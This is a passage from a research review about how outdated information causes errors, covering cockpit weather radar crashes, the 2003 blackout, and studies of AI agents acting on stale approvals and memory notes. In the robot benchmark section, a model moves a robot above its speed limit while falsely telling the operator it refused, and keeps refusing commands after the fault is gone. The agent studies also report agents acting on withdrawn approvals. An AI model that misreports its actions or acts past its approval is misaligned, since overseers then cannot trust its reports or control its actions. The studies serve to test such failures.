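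Given these recoveries, the evidence that errors generally compound in human-machine teams is weak. Experiments provide good evidence that false or outdated beliefs cause later mistakes, and the coffee robot example shows that a repair can go wrong. But no study in this section shows that an operator's mistake raises the overall chance of another, and people often intervened when errors were easy to see. Compounding is more plausible when a stale belief hides the first error, but the studies that recorded errors as they arose are poorly suited to finding such cases because someone had to notice an error to record it.

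## Accident investigations involving outdated information

Accident investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they can find false beliefs that nobody noticed at the time. Official reports on cockpit weather displays and on the North American blackout of 2003 are detailed enough for readers to compare what was true with what people saw and did. The pilots used weather pictures that were older than their labels indicated, and the grid operators assumed nothing had changed because their broken alarm system gave no alarms. Neither case involves a machine explaining itself.

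### What the age label left out

Many pilots of light aircraft rely on images from NEXRAD, a US network of ground-based weather radars. A service provider combines data from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and sends it to the aircraft. The cockpit display shows the mosaic and its age.

Each step in producing and displaying a radar mosaic adds delay. *Nulled NEXRAD Radar Latency Research* (Dumont, Kessinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that a radar typically takes five to six minutes to scan the sky at all its angles, and that most systems wait for the whole scan before processing it. The data then go to the US weather agency, the provider builds and transmits the mosaic, and the display draws it. The displayed picture keeps ageing until the next one arrives.

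The displayed age was the time since the provider assembled the mosaic, not since the radar observed the weather, so it left out any delays between the two.

In June 2012, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, warned pilots about this in a safety alert, *Actual Age of NEXRAD Data Can Differ Significantly From Age Indicated on Display*. The weather is always older than the label, and in extreme cases the gap can reach 15 to 20 minutes. The NTSB called gaps that long atypical, as AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays* notes. (AOPA is an association of aircraft owners and pilots.)

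No single age could be right for a whole mosaic, because the radars' scans aren't synchronized. *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age Differences and Impacts on Aviation*, by Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves, maps the age of the data within one mosaic from December 2017. The age ranged from three or four minutes in central Louisiana to more than 13 minutes a few hundred kilometres away.

### The helicopter that tried to beat a storm

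The alert cites two fatal accidents. In the first, on 25 March 2010, a medical helicopter pilot had delivered a patient to a hospital in Jackson, Tennessee, and wanted to return to base near Brownsville before a storm arrived. Plane Crash Map's *N855HW accident description*, which reproduces the NTSB's narrative, says he phoned a colleague at the base, who looked at radar on a computer and put the storm's speed at about 25 mph. The pilot thought he had about 18 minutes to get home. He took off at 5:51 with two nurses on board and crashed at about 6:00, 2.5 miles short of the base, killing all three.

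The storm was moving at about 61 knots, or 70 mph. Roughly halfway through the flight, the cockpit display received a single radar image. The image was labeled as about one minute old, but according to the alert it was about five minutes old. It showed the severe weather seven miles from the base when the weather was just reaching the base.

The two errors made each other worse. At 25 mph, a storm seven miles away would take 17 minutes to arrive, but at 70 mph it would take six, and about five of those had already passed.

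The old image can't explain the decision to take off, because it arrived several minutes later. It might have encouraged the pilot to continue, but nothing shows that he looked at it. The false belief had at least one source outside the cockpit. The pilot's colleague checked the computer again, saw the storm about 18 miles from the base, and told one of the nurses by phone that she "had the weather beat".

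A newer image would not have corrected the wrong speed either. The correct speed was available elsewhere, and MemphisWeather.blog (2010) reports that the National Weather Service gave the speed of the line of storms as 60 mph.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites the pilot's decision to fly into approaching bad weather and doesn't mention the age of the radar image. According to the report, as quoted in *Heading for Home* (Werfelman, 2012), the pilot could have stayed at the hospital but made "a risky decision to attempt to outrun the storm".

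### The aircraft that flew into new rain

The second accident provides better evidence that the pilot relied on old radar. On the night of 19 December 2011, a Piper light aircraft with five people on board broke up near Bryan, Texas. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash quotes the pilot's radio conversation with an air traffic controller.

At 21:19, the pilot said he was looking at his NEXRAD display and suggested a new heading. The controller replied that it would take him into moderate to heavy rain. At 21:32, the controller saw him skirting the edge of some rain, and the pilot said he saw the same and was heading south to find a "hole". A minute later, the controller pointed out a heavy to extreme storm cell about eight miles away, and the pilot decided to hold his heading until he was south of it. At 21:37, he turned further left, saying he was nearly past a storm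 on his right.

All these choices depended on knowing where the rain ended, and the rain was changing. Radar scans from 21:36 showed a new area of rain forming southwest of the accident site. By about 21:41, strong radar echoes lay directly ahead of the aircraft. At 21:42, the controller told the pilot that he was heading into heavy weather, and the pilot answered, "We're in some bad weather here." Radar contact ended at 21:44.

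According to the alert, the last three images the pilot received should each have shown an age of one minute, but the weather in them was about six, seven and almost eight minutes old. His display should still have shown him clear of the rain.

The figure most often quoted for this accident, 8 minutes 22 seconds, is slightly longer. The NTSB got it by matching a satellite image stamped 21:45 to the radar scan it most resembled. The pilot may never have seen that image, because it is stamped a minute after the last radar contact. In the summary of the same report, the NTSB says the display would have shown conditions from "a couple of minutes earlier", which doesn't fit its detailed calculation.

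The NTSB lists the pilot's reliance on outdated radar information as a contributing cause. His radio messages show that he was using the display, but he never mentioned the age label, so nobody knows whether he thought the image was one minute old. The controller, who had separate radar, also approved the pilot's turn at 21:37. The manual for the pilot's display warned against using the images to fly through hazardous weather.

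Pilots disagreed about how much the label had misled anyone. Air Facts Journal objected that instructors had long taught that the displayed age was that of the picture, not the weather it showed. But Kenny, writing for AOPA, reports that pilots at the Brownsville helicopter's company estimated the total delay at anywhere from 30 seconds to six minutes. Instructors may well have taught the distinction correctly to pilots who later forgot it or never learned how much older the weather could be than the picture.

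### When the label wasn't the main problem

A third accident, less than three weeks before the alert, suggests that an accurate label would not have been enough. On 31 May 2012, a pilot near Macon, Mississippi, was looking for a way through a line of thunderstorms. He told a controller that a storm had filled the gap he was aiming for, and that he would try another gap ten miles north. His aircraft broke up in a heavy storm.

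The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on that crash says the image probably on his display showed him clear of rain and had an indicated age of six to seven minutes, so he could have seen that it was not current. He also knew that one gap had just closed. The NTSB named his decision to continue as the cause, with inexperience and reliance on the radar images as contributing factors. The display unit kept no record, so investigators worked out what it had shown from the provider's data.

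Fresher data would not always help. In another accident, the NTSB found that a rain shower had probably developed at about the moment the aircraft reached it, too late to appear on a delayed image.

A later crash provides the clearest evidence that a pilot trusted the display over a person. The NTSB (2023) found that the pilot chose a route based on the weather on his display instead of the one a controller suggested, and flew into a rain shower that broke up the aircraft. The crash happened after the alert was published, so the alert had not eliminated the problem. Researchers have since tested displays that shift storms to their likely current position.

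### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, on lines that the utility FirstEnergy operated. The table follows the task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*. AEP is a neighbouring utility that shared one of the lines.

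| Time | What happened on the grid | What happened in FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The main lines were working | The alarm software stalled without warning |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line cut out and reconnected | No alarm. AEP called about it at 14:32, but the operators had seen nothing |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line failed | No alarm |
| 15:19 | No further main line had failed | AEP called again with confirmation. The operators replied that they had no alarms |
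| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line failed | No alarm. Calls about disturbances followed, and an operator suspected "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line failed for good | At 15:42, an operator told computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line failed, and the blackout spread | The operators had not disconnected any customers to reduce the load |

FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting valid live data all afternoon and sending it to neighbouring organizations. The operators could have found the failed lines by checking their screens one by one, but they normally relied on alarms to know where to look, and nothing warned them that the alarms had stopped. Their belief that the system was sound had been true at 14:14, but by 15:42 three major lines had failed.

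Some equipment also made old readings look current. After two servers failed, the paper in several chart recorders kept moving while the pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the problem.

### Old line status at the regional coordinator

MISO, the organization responsible for monitoring reliability across the region, should have been a second safeguard. Its software normally combined live measurements with a model of the grid every five minutes so that other programs could check what would happen if another line failed.

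At 12:15, the software gave a poor result because the model still listed a failed line as working. An analyst corrected the line's status but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. By the time staff noticed this at about 14:40, another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had failed, and the model listed that one as working too. At 15:09, an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that basis. The software was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

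Even the warnings were sometimes out of date. At 15:36, MISO called FirstEnergy about an overload that would occur if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, but that line had already been out for four minutes.

### Chances to stop the blackout

AEP first called 33 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed. The line it called about had already reconnected, so its current readings might have looked normal, but the missing alarm was a clue. FirstEnergy staff discussed the lack of any indication at 14:51 but didn't pursue it.

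Computer staff had another chance to discover the alarm failure. They knew that the servers had failed, restarted one at 15:08, and saw that all its programs were running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff didn't ask the control room about them.

After the Harding–Chamberlin power line failed, industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make the grid safe against another failure. The Hanna–Juniper line failed 26 minutes later. Even operators who knew about the first failure might not have finished in time.

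The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. The task force added that 15:46 may already have been too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for disconnecting customers, could disconnect few of them remotely, and had given its operators no simulator training for emergencies. Better information would have given the operators more time, but they might not have used it well.

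### The operators' errors and the failing lines

In the physical cascade, one line failure made the next more likely even without human error, because a failed line's power shifts to other lines. After Hanna–Juniper failed, the load on Star–South Canton rose from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. Later failures overloaded smaller lines, which sagged and failed in turn.

The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched an overgrown tree and failed, and trees also brought down the Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton lines. The operators' false belief didn't cause these first failures, but the operators missed opportunities to interrupt the cascade.

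It is harder to say whether the operators' own errors propagated. They dismissed AEP's call at 14:32 and again at 15:19, but the silent alarms explain both dismissals. Investigators cannot show that the first dismissal made the second more likely, because they cannot compare this control room with a similar one where operators took the first call seriously. Following up the first call would plausibly have exposed the alarm failure and prevented the later errors, but investigators can only infer this.

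### A valve light that was wrong but not old

Some displays mislead even when their information is current. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed whether the system was commanding the valve to open, not whether the valve was actually open. When the light went out, operators thought the valve had closed.

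The light correctly showed the current command to the valve, so updating it faster would not have helped, but a sensor on the valve could have revealed the problem. FirstEnergy's computer staff made a similar mistake when they assumed the alarm program was working because it was running. By contrast, a newer radar scan could have shown the Bryan pilot at least some of the rain ahead.

### What accident reports can and cannot establish

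Accident reports can establish the order of events, sometimes to the second, which can rule out some explanations. For example, the Brownsville image arrived too late to have caused the takeoff. Reports are less reliable about what people believed. FirstEnergy's recorded phone calls show what operators said at the time, but the only evidence from the pilots is a few radio messages or a colleague's memory of a phone call. Even in the blackout investigation, one operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

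The calls to FirstEnergy seem to point to the same problem more clearly when read one after another than they did at the time, when different people took them in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs. Some of the information was also wrong. A tree-trimming crew reported a fault on a line that was still carrying power, when the fault was on the nearby Hanna–Juniper line. AEP had good data, but at 15:20 it decided to treat its own equipment's readings as a "fluke".

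Most accidents also have several causes, and investigators can't observe what would have happened without one of them. The task force blamed overgrown trees, poor understanding of the grid and weak support from the regional coordinator, as well as the operators' lack of awareness. The radar accidents also involved fast-changing storms and risky decisions. An investigator can call old information a contributing cause without being able to estimate how likely the accident would have been with fresh information.

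The largest gap in the evidence is data on uneventful cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pilots make 10,000 flights near storms with these displays and five of them crash. The images were older than labeled on all five flights, but also on the other 9,995, because the label always understated the age of the weather. To find out how much this error matters, researchers would have to compare the accident rate on flights where the label was off by two minutes with the rate where it was off by eight. They would also need to count the storms that pilots avoided because they had the display, which accident reports don't record.

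## Old information in work with AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by editing code, ordering supplies or moving a robot. The person in charge follows this work mainly through the agent's written reports and requests for approval. The agent is therefore reporting on its own work, whereas the pilots and grid operators relied on instruments for information about weather and power lines.

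An agent usually keeps working while a person reads its explanation, so it may be several steps ahead by the time they finish. Other agents may be changing the same files or spending from the same budget. A developer who reads "all tests pass" may not know that another agent has since changed the code those tests covered. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and these notes can go out of date.

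### Work that continues while a person decides

In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an organization of AI agents that write software together and set their own working rules. They tried two ways for a person to take part, both with an assistant agent called a secretary. In the first, the secretary did work for the person, who still had to make sense of most of the organization's tasks, reviews and rules. In the second, the secretary summarized these and raised only the matters that needed human judgement. Four members of the research team who had not helped to design or build the system used both.

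People found the summaries consistently easier to follow, but they still couldn't keep up. Work continued elsewhere while they read, looked at evidence or decided. Another agent with enough authority over a pending item could settle it before the person answered.

A good summary reduces the time a person spends reading but not the time they spend thinking. Suppose the agents change something relevant to a decision every ten minutes on average. By the survival formula, if a person takes five minutes to decide, the chance that nothing relevant changes in that time is 61%. A summary that cuts the decision time to two minutes raises the chance to 82%.

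The person could also pause the whole organization. This kept the facts from changing while they thought, but it limited the agents to human speed. If an hour of the agents' work requires 12 two-minute decisions, pausing for each one turns that hour into 84 minutes. These numbers are invented, because Du and colleagues measured neither the slowdown nor anyone's errors. Their findings are the impressions of four insiders. Du and colleagues also list compromises, such as pausing only before actions that can't be undone, but did not test them.

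### Approvals that go stale

Suppose a team has a budget of $1,000, and an agent asks a manager to approve a $600 purchase. The manager sees that the budget covers it and approves. Before the agent places the order, another agent spends $500 on something else. The first agent then places its order, and the team has spent $1,100.

The manager was right to approve the order, but the approval was stale by the time the agent acted on it because the facts behind it had changed. Software that looks for two agents changing the same record could miss the problem, because the two orders are separate records that share only a budget. Telling the manager about the $500 wouldn't be enough unless the manager remembered the pending order and withdrew the approval.

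In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) tested this kind of failure with a scripted purchasing process. In each run, 256 purchasing jobs competed for shared budgets and stock, and a fifth of them required approval. The test used no language model, and a one-second wait stood in for the manager's approval. Two existing tools for controlling agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, checked the team budget and stock before the wait. A third system checked again at the moment of purchase. The table gives averages over five runs.

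| System | Purchases completed | Completed on outdated facts | Approvals | Approvals that went stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 41.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Rechecking at purchase | 70.6 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |

Rechecking stopped every purchase based on outdated facts, but it doesn't keep approvals valid. In another test, Peng and Wu had competing transfers draw on the same budgets while other transfers awaited approval. The competing transfers went through first, and rechecking then rejected every transfer that had been waiting. In the manager's case, a recheck would show $500 left and block the $600 order, so the manager would have to decide again. Peng and Wu also tried setting the money aside during the wait, which kept the approvals valid.

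The failure rates are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in real offices. The researchers made conflicts common by sending half the jobs to the same team and the same item, but a real manager may take an hour to answer, which leaves far more time for the budget to change.

### Old approvals that are still good

An old approval can still be sound, like the report of the mannequin that hadn't moved. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent about to publish a copy of validated data. Just before it does, someone may update an audit note, or the data may fail a new validation. Either change gives the record a new version number, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe.

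In scripted database tests of 16 kinds of operation, a check that refused to act whenever there was a new version blocked 80% of actions when the change was harmless. A second check, which looked only at the relevant facts, blocked none of them. Neither check let an unsafe action through under the conditions the researchers had planned for. But when they added five hazards that the list of relevant facts didn't cover, the second check missed all five, because it relies on someone knowing in advance what an approval depends on.

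The version check also failed when it relied on the version number the agent reported. Some language models reported a different number from the one they had read, and the wrong number sometimes matched the new version. Across three small models, this let unsafe actions through in 4.9% of decisions. When the software kept its own record of what the model had read, the figure was zero. An age label that an agent writes into its own report could be unreliable for the same reason.

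The approver can also be a language model, and its approval can fail because of bad judgement or because of delay. *Approved Too Late* (2026) separates these causes by replacing the model's verdicts with ones known to be correct at the time, so that any later failure comes from the delay.

### Stale approvals in products

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security notices about since-fixed faults in three agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after a person had approved it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed in the meantime, but the product did something that the approval had never covered. Two software frameworks for building agents also ran approved actions without rechecking the approval or the facts behind it. These findings show that stale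 approvals occur outside the laboratory, but not how often or how much harm they do.

An agent could in principle notice the change on its own. Santos-Grueiro gave five models office-type tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how often each model completed the task anyway.

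| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.)

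A notice worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Likewise, most people in pilot tests of the Minecraft search task did not ask for any information.

Ordinary performance scores can miss cases where an agent acts on outdated information. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, four of the five models acted on an approval that the customer had just withdrawn. The scorer gave them full marks because it checked only whether the database ended up as expected.

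### Notes that outlive the facts

An agent that remembers earlier tasks doesn't have to rediscover everything, but its notes seldom have an expiry date. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search finds it more readily. The 435 works they reviewed focused more on storing and retrieving such records than on correcting or withdrawing them.

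In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage one bad record can do. They gave a coding agent 150 tasks, of which 125 called for an action and 25 for a refusal to act. In one example, the agent proposes to overwrite a branch of the code because it relies on a note that the branch is unprotected, but the team has protected the branch since the note was written. The researchers ran the tasks with the key record correct, wrong or missing, and changed nothing else. They also tested a method that finds the records behind a proposed action, checks them against the current state of the project or with the developer, and repairs them before the agent acts.

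| Key record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Missing | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, then checked and repaired | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the bad record made the agent safer but hardly more useful, since it then lacked a fact it needed. Telling the agent to check the current state of its workspace didn't help much either. The agent checked in 105 of 150 runs, but only 42% of all runs ended well.

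Only some of these records were out of date, and the rest were wrong for other reasons. The results probably still apply to outdated records, because an agent that doesn't check a note will act on it the same way whether it was once true or never was. They don't show how common bad records are, because the researchers planted one in every task.

The damage also lasts. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything between tasks except the agent's memory. The agent got 1% of the later tasks right when the bad record was left in place, and 93% when the method repaired the record along the way. These failures accumulate but don't propagate from one task to the next, because they all come from a single false record. In the X-ray laboratory, the lead agent's false beliefs may have come from having too little memory.

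### From the agent's memory to the person's decision

Suppose the agent with the old note asks a developer, "May I overwrite this branch? It is unprotected." The message accurately gives the agent's reason, but the information that the branch is unprotected may be months old. The developer sees a sensible reason in a new message and says yes. The developer now shares the agent's outdated belief, and the approval makes it look as if somebody has checked it.

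In the benchmark *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) sent scripted commands and made-up sensor readings to language models that were supposed to control a humanoid robot safely. One rule told the models not to move the robot while its camera was disconnected. In four of five sessions with the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands after the camera had reconnected, for up to eight commands in a row, because it still relied on the earlier "disconnected" status. An operator who believed the camera was still disconnected might look for a loose cable. The two other cloud models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, didn't make this mistake. All three models are now old.

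The mistake disappeared when the researchers kept only the last 20 messages and a short summary of the rest. But GPT-4o-mini's safety violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. As with the coding agent's notes, removing old information also removed some that the model needed.

The same model once carried out a command to move at 50% speed, although the limit near a person was 30%. At the same time, it sent the operator a message that it had rejected the command, which was false from the start rather than stale.

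Giving a reason for an action could help the person asked to approve it if the reason prompts them to check the underlying fact. Peng and colleagues compared bare requests for approval with requests that explained the action, using the incorrect records from their main test. Explanations raised the rate of correct outcomes only from 36.0% to 40.7%. Neither kind of request led to an unsafe action, but most of the tasks that called for action went undone, since refusing an action doesn't correct the record behind it. The developers in this test were simulated, so it can't show whether a real person would have checked the fact or just believed it.

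### How long a language-model robot takes to respond

When a robot has to consult a language model before moving, the person's instruction is several seconds old by the time the robot acts on it. In Bajrami and colleagues' benchmark, the three cloud models had median response times of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds, depending on the model and how much history it received. With the full history, one in twenty GPT-4o-mini responses took 13 seconds or more. A smaller model running on a local computer had a median of 1.3 seconds but broke the safety rules far more often.

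*Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer delay for a robot that holds parts and fetches tools for a worker. The robot moves about 30 seconds after an instruction such as "move a little more to the left". The model takes about 18 seconds to choose a new grip, and a second check of that choice takes about 13.

Whether this matters depends on how quickly the scene changes. The table shows the chance that a fact still holds after each delay, calculated with the survival formula.

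| The fact changes on average every | After 5 seconds | After 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 61% | 5% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |

A screwdriver in its stand or a metal frame on a bench belongs in the bottom row. Kato and colleagues consider their system fast enough for its present tasks, but fine adjustment is still slow. The robot finishes one instruction before taking the next, so the worker has to move and wait. Five small corrections would take at least two and a half minutes. A faster model chose a grip in 3.6 seconds, but it often picked the opposite direction. Without any checks, it made the right movement in 87% of simulated steps, compared with 94% for the slower model.

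A person walking past the robot belongs in the top row. The benchmark's rules required the robot to stop if anyone came within half a metre. Someone walking at one metre per second covers four to six metres while a cloud model responds, so a path that was clear when the command was given may be blocked when the robot moves. The robot's distance reading would be somewhat fresher, because the model retrieves it partway through its response. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple programs on the robot must handle emergency stops, and that language models should make only decisions that can wait for a turn in a conversation.

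### Evidence about people's mistakes

There are good reasons to expect people to act on old reports from agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, reviews research on how people supervise agents. Agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Relying on the plan is risky if the agent changes it after the developer has read it.

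Evidence of the resulting mistakes is limited. The purchasing, database and robot-benchmark results come from scripts, and the memory tests used simulated developers. Four people tried the agent organization, but nobody counted their errors.

Peng and colleagues audited 100 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents, which is the closest thing to evidence from ordinary use. A language model picked out 60 possible cases in which an agent kept using old information despite newer evidence and something then went wrong. The researchers kept 40 after checking the quoted passages and the order of events. The consequences included failed tasks, unsafe changes and users having to correct the agent, so people caught at least some of these errors. The audit did not trace what the users believed.

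## Tests of ways to break the chain

Designers can try to break the chain between a stale explanation and a later error at any point, from the delivery of the message to the operator's response to a surprise. Researchers have tested some remedies on people and others only in simulations, and several are still proposals.

### Shorter messages when time is short

A faster radio doesn't reduce the time it takes to speak a sentence. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) trained a spoken assistant to weigh a message's detail against the time a person needs to hear and understand it. They assumed that each word takes about 0.3 seconds.

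In the researchers' driving example, another car is merging from the right. The assistant could say, "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right," which takes 3.3 seconds. If the driver listens to the end and then takes an assumed 0.6 seconds to react, the car travels 117 metres at 30 metres per second before it starts to slow. "Slow down!" cuts this to 36 metres, but a driver who doesn't know the reason may brake too hard, and the car behind may run into them.

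Putting the instruction first avoids much of this conflict. In another of their examples, "Shift right, car merging from the left side", the driver knows what to do after two words and can start to move after 1.2 seconds, while the assistant is still giving the reason.

Hsu and colleagues tested an assistant that learned by trial and error when to speak, what to speak about, how early in the sentence to put the instruction, and how long to speak. It could also stop mid-message if the situation changed. They compared it with simpler versions in a driving simulation and in a game about landing a spacecraft among hidden danger zones.

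| What the assistant allowed for | Successful drives | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 28% | 22% |
| Time to speak | 87% | 94% |
| Time to speak and time to react | 93% | 97% |

The paper's summary reports an improvement of more than 40% over methods that ignore delay, and these figures show a larger one. Most of the improvement came from allowing for speaking time.

All the drivers and pilots were simulated, and the results depend heavily on how fast they reacted. Assistants trained on reaction times averaging 0.6 seconds never succeeded when the pilots took 0.9 seconds to react. Even an assistant trained for the slower reaction succeeded only 11% of the time. A real person who is tired or surprised could easily take longer than 0.9 seconds.

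The simulation also can't show how much real drivers would gain from extra detail. Longer messages raised the success rate in driving from 93% to 97%, but the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to follow longer messages for more time. A real driver might also find an incomplete sentence confusing.

This remedy is most useful when the whole event lasts a few seconds. It would have made little difference in the robot example, where the message went stale after the operator had read it.

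### Messages that stay true for longer

When a message will be old by the time somebody uses it, it helps to describe something that changes slowly. Suppose a robot changes direction every five seconds on average and changes corridor every five minutes. After 30 seconds, the survival formula gives "turning left" a 0.2% chance of still being true and "searching the east corridor" a 90% chance.

Robot A's message already named a corridor and still went stale. "Searching whichever corridors are open, starting in the east" would have remained true after the robot turned back, and the operator would have known that the robot might go west. But the operator would not have known where the robot was, which they needed to know before sending robot B anywhere. Making a message general enough to stay true can also make it useless for decisions.

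The closest evidence for this remedy comes from the Minecraft experiment. People predicted the robot's next action better when they saw its decision rules, but not when they saw only its current action. The experiment didn't compare showing goals with showing actions.

Another way to keep a message true is for the system to commit to its plan for a set time. Suppose an agent chooses a plan, keeps to it for T seconds, and then chooses again. If it would otherwise change plans at rate r and never return to an old one, the share of its time that it spends on a plan it would have dropped is

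wasted share = 1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT).

An agent that commits to each plan for ten seconds wastes 8% of its time if it would otherwise change plans once a minute, and 57% if it would otherwise change them every five seconds. Keeping messages true therefore wastes the most time for the agents whose messages go stale fastest.

How much harm it does to hold an agent to a commitment depends on why the agent would change course. The cooking agent often switched back and forth between subtasks while steadily doing one job, so holding it to one subtask might have done little harm. Robot A had come to a blocked doorway, and waiting there to keep its commitment would have achieved nothing. Commitments need exceptions for cases like this, and the operator needs to be told about them, which is again a problem when the radio link is broken.

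Dix, Turchi and colleagues, in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, propose a different kind of commitment, in which a system's explanations constrain its later decisions. They compare the system to a person who says they prefer sausages to poultry and is then expected to choose sausages. In the strictest version, the system stores each explanation as a rule and applies that rule, instead of its usual method, to any sufficiently similar case. A robot that had said "I turn back at deep water" would turn back at the next deep puddle, even if its usual method judged the puddle safe to cross.

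This makes the explanation more dependable but may make the decision worse, because explanations often simplify. Designers also have to define "similar enough" and decide what happens when two stored rules conflict. Dix and colleagues describe how to build such systems but didn't test one with users. Their method would keep a robot's reasoning consistent but wouldn't show the operator which corridor the robot is in.

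### Giving each reason when it is needed

An explanation given in full at the start of a task may be old by the time the operator needs the last part. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split explanations into parts and gave each part during the task. In their example, a voice assistant waits until its owner is about to make coffee to mention that the beans have run out, and until it is time to call a taxi to mention that the car has broken down.

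The method compares the robot's plan with the plan a person would expect, given what that person knows. At the first action where the two differ, the system supplies a few missing facts that make the action understandable, then looks for the next difference. The three versions differ in how much of the plan has to make sense at each point. One considers all the actions so far, another only the next action, and the third accepts any equally good plan the person might have in mind.

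In the experiment, people supervised a simulated Mars rover while also solving puzzles. They judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. The researchers had left some facts out of the instructions, such as the need to calibrate the camera before taking a picture, so some sensible actions looked odd. Only two actions, which the researchers had inserted at random, deserved to be questioned.

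| Timing of the explanation | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| Split at random and spread evenly | 75% | 8.8 |
| Each part when needed (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Splitting the explanation at random made people less accurate than giving it all at once, so the benefit seems to come from getting the right reason at the right moment. People also reported a lower workload when they got each part as they needed it.

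The researchers recruited 150 people but analysed only 94, because they excluded anyone who had not identified the two random actions. Finding those actions was part of the task, so the exclusions could have distorted the comparison. But each group kept between 18 and 20 of its 30 members, so timing seems to have had little effect on the number of exclusions.

The rover never changed its plan, so none of its explanations could go stale. A reason given just before an action should have less time to go out of date, but this experiment doesn't test that. The method also needs a working link throughout the task, so Robot A would have delivered the first parts of its explanation and then gone silent. In one version, the system worked out all the parts in advance, so it would have to start again if the plan changed.

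### Briefings before a task and reviews after it

Another proposal is to do much of the explaining before or after the task. Experienced human teams often say little during critical work because they have trained and planned together, and they go over what happened afterwards. Similarly, an operator could learn before a search what the robots do at blocked doorways, and find out afterwards why one of them went west.

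A briefing like this might have helped robot A's operator by offering an explanation for the unsearched corridor other than a breakdown. It also would not have taken the operator's attention during the search.

A briefing is usually the oldest information that anyone uses during a task, so it should cover only what is likely to last, such as goals, rules and known weaknesses. The operator still needs live messages about where the robots are. A briefing can also go out of date between missions if new software changes the robots' behaviour, which is why compatible updates matter. A review after the task can help only with later missions. The case for briefings and reviews rests on a comparison with human teams, which doesn't show how well people would remember a robot's rules under pressure.

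### Showing that a message may be out of date

A timestamp shows the operator how old a message is if it gives the time of the original observation. The pilots' weather displays instead show the time when a provider assembled the picture. Timestamps are easy to add, but the operator still has to notice them, remember them, and estimate what may have changed since the observation. The timeline in the Moon-driving experiment gave people exact information about delay but did not measurably help them, so a timestamp alone may not help much either.

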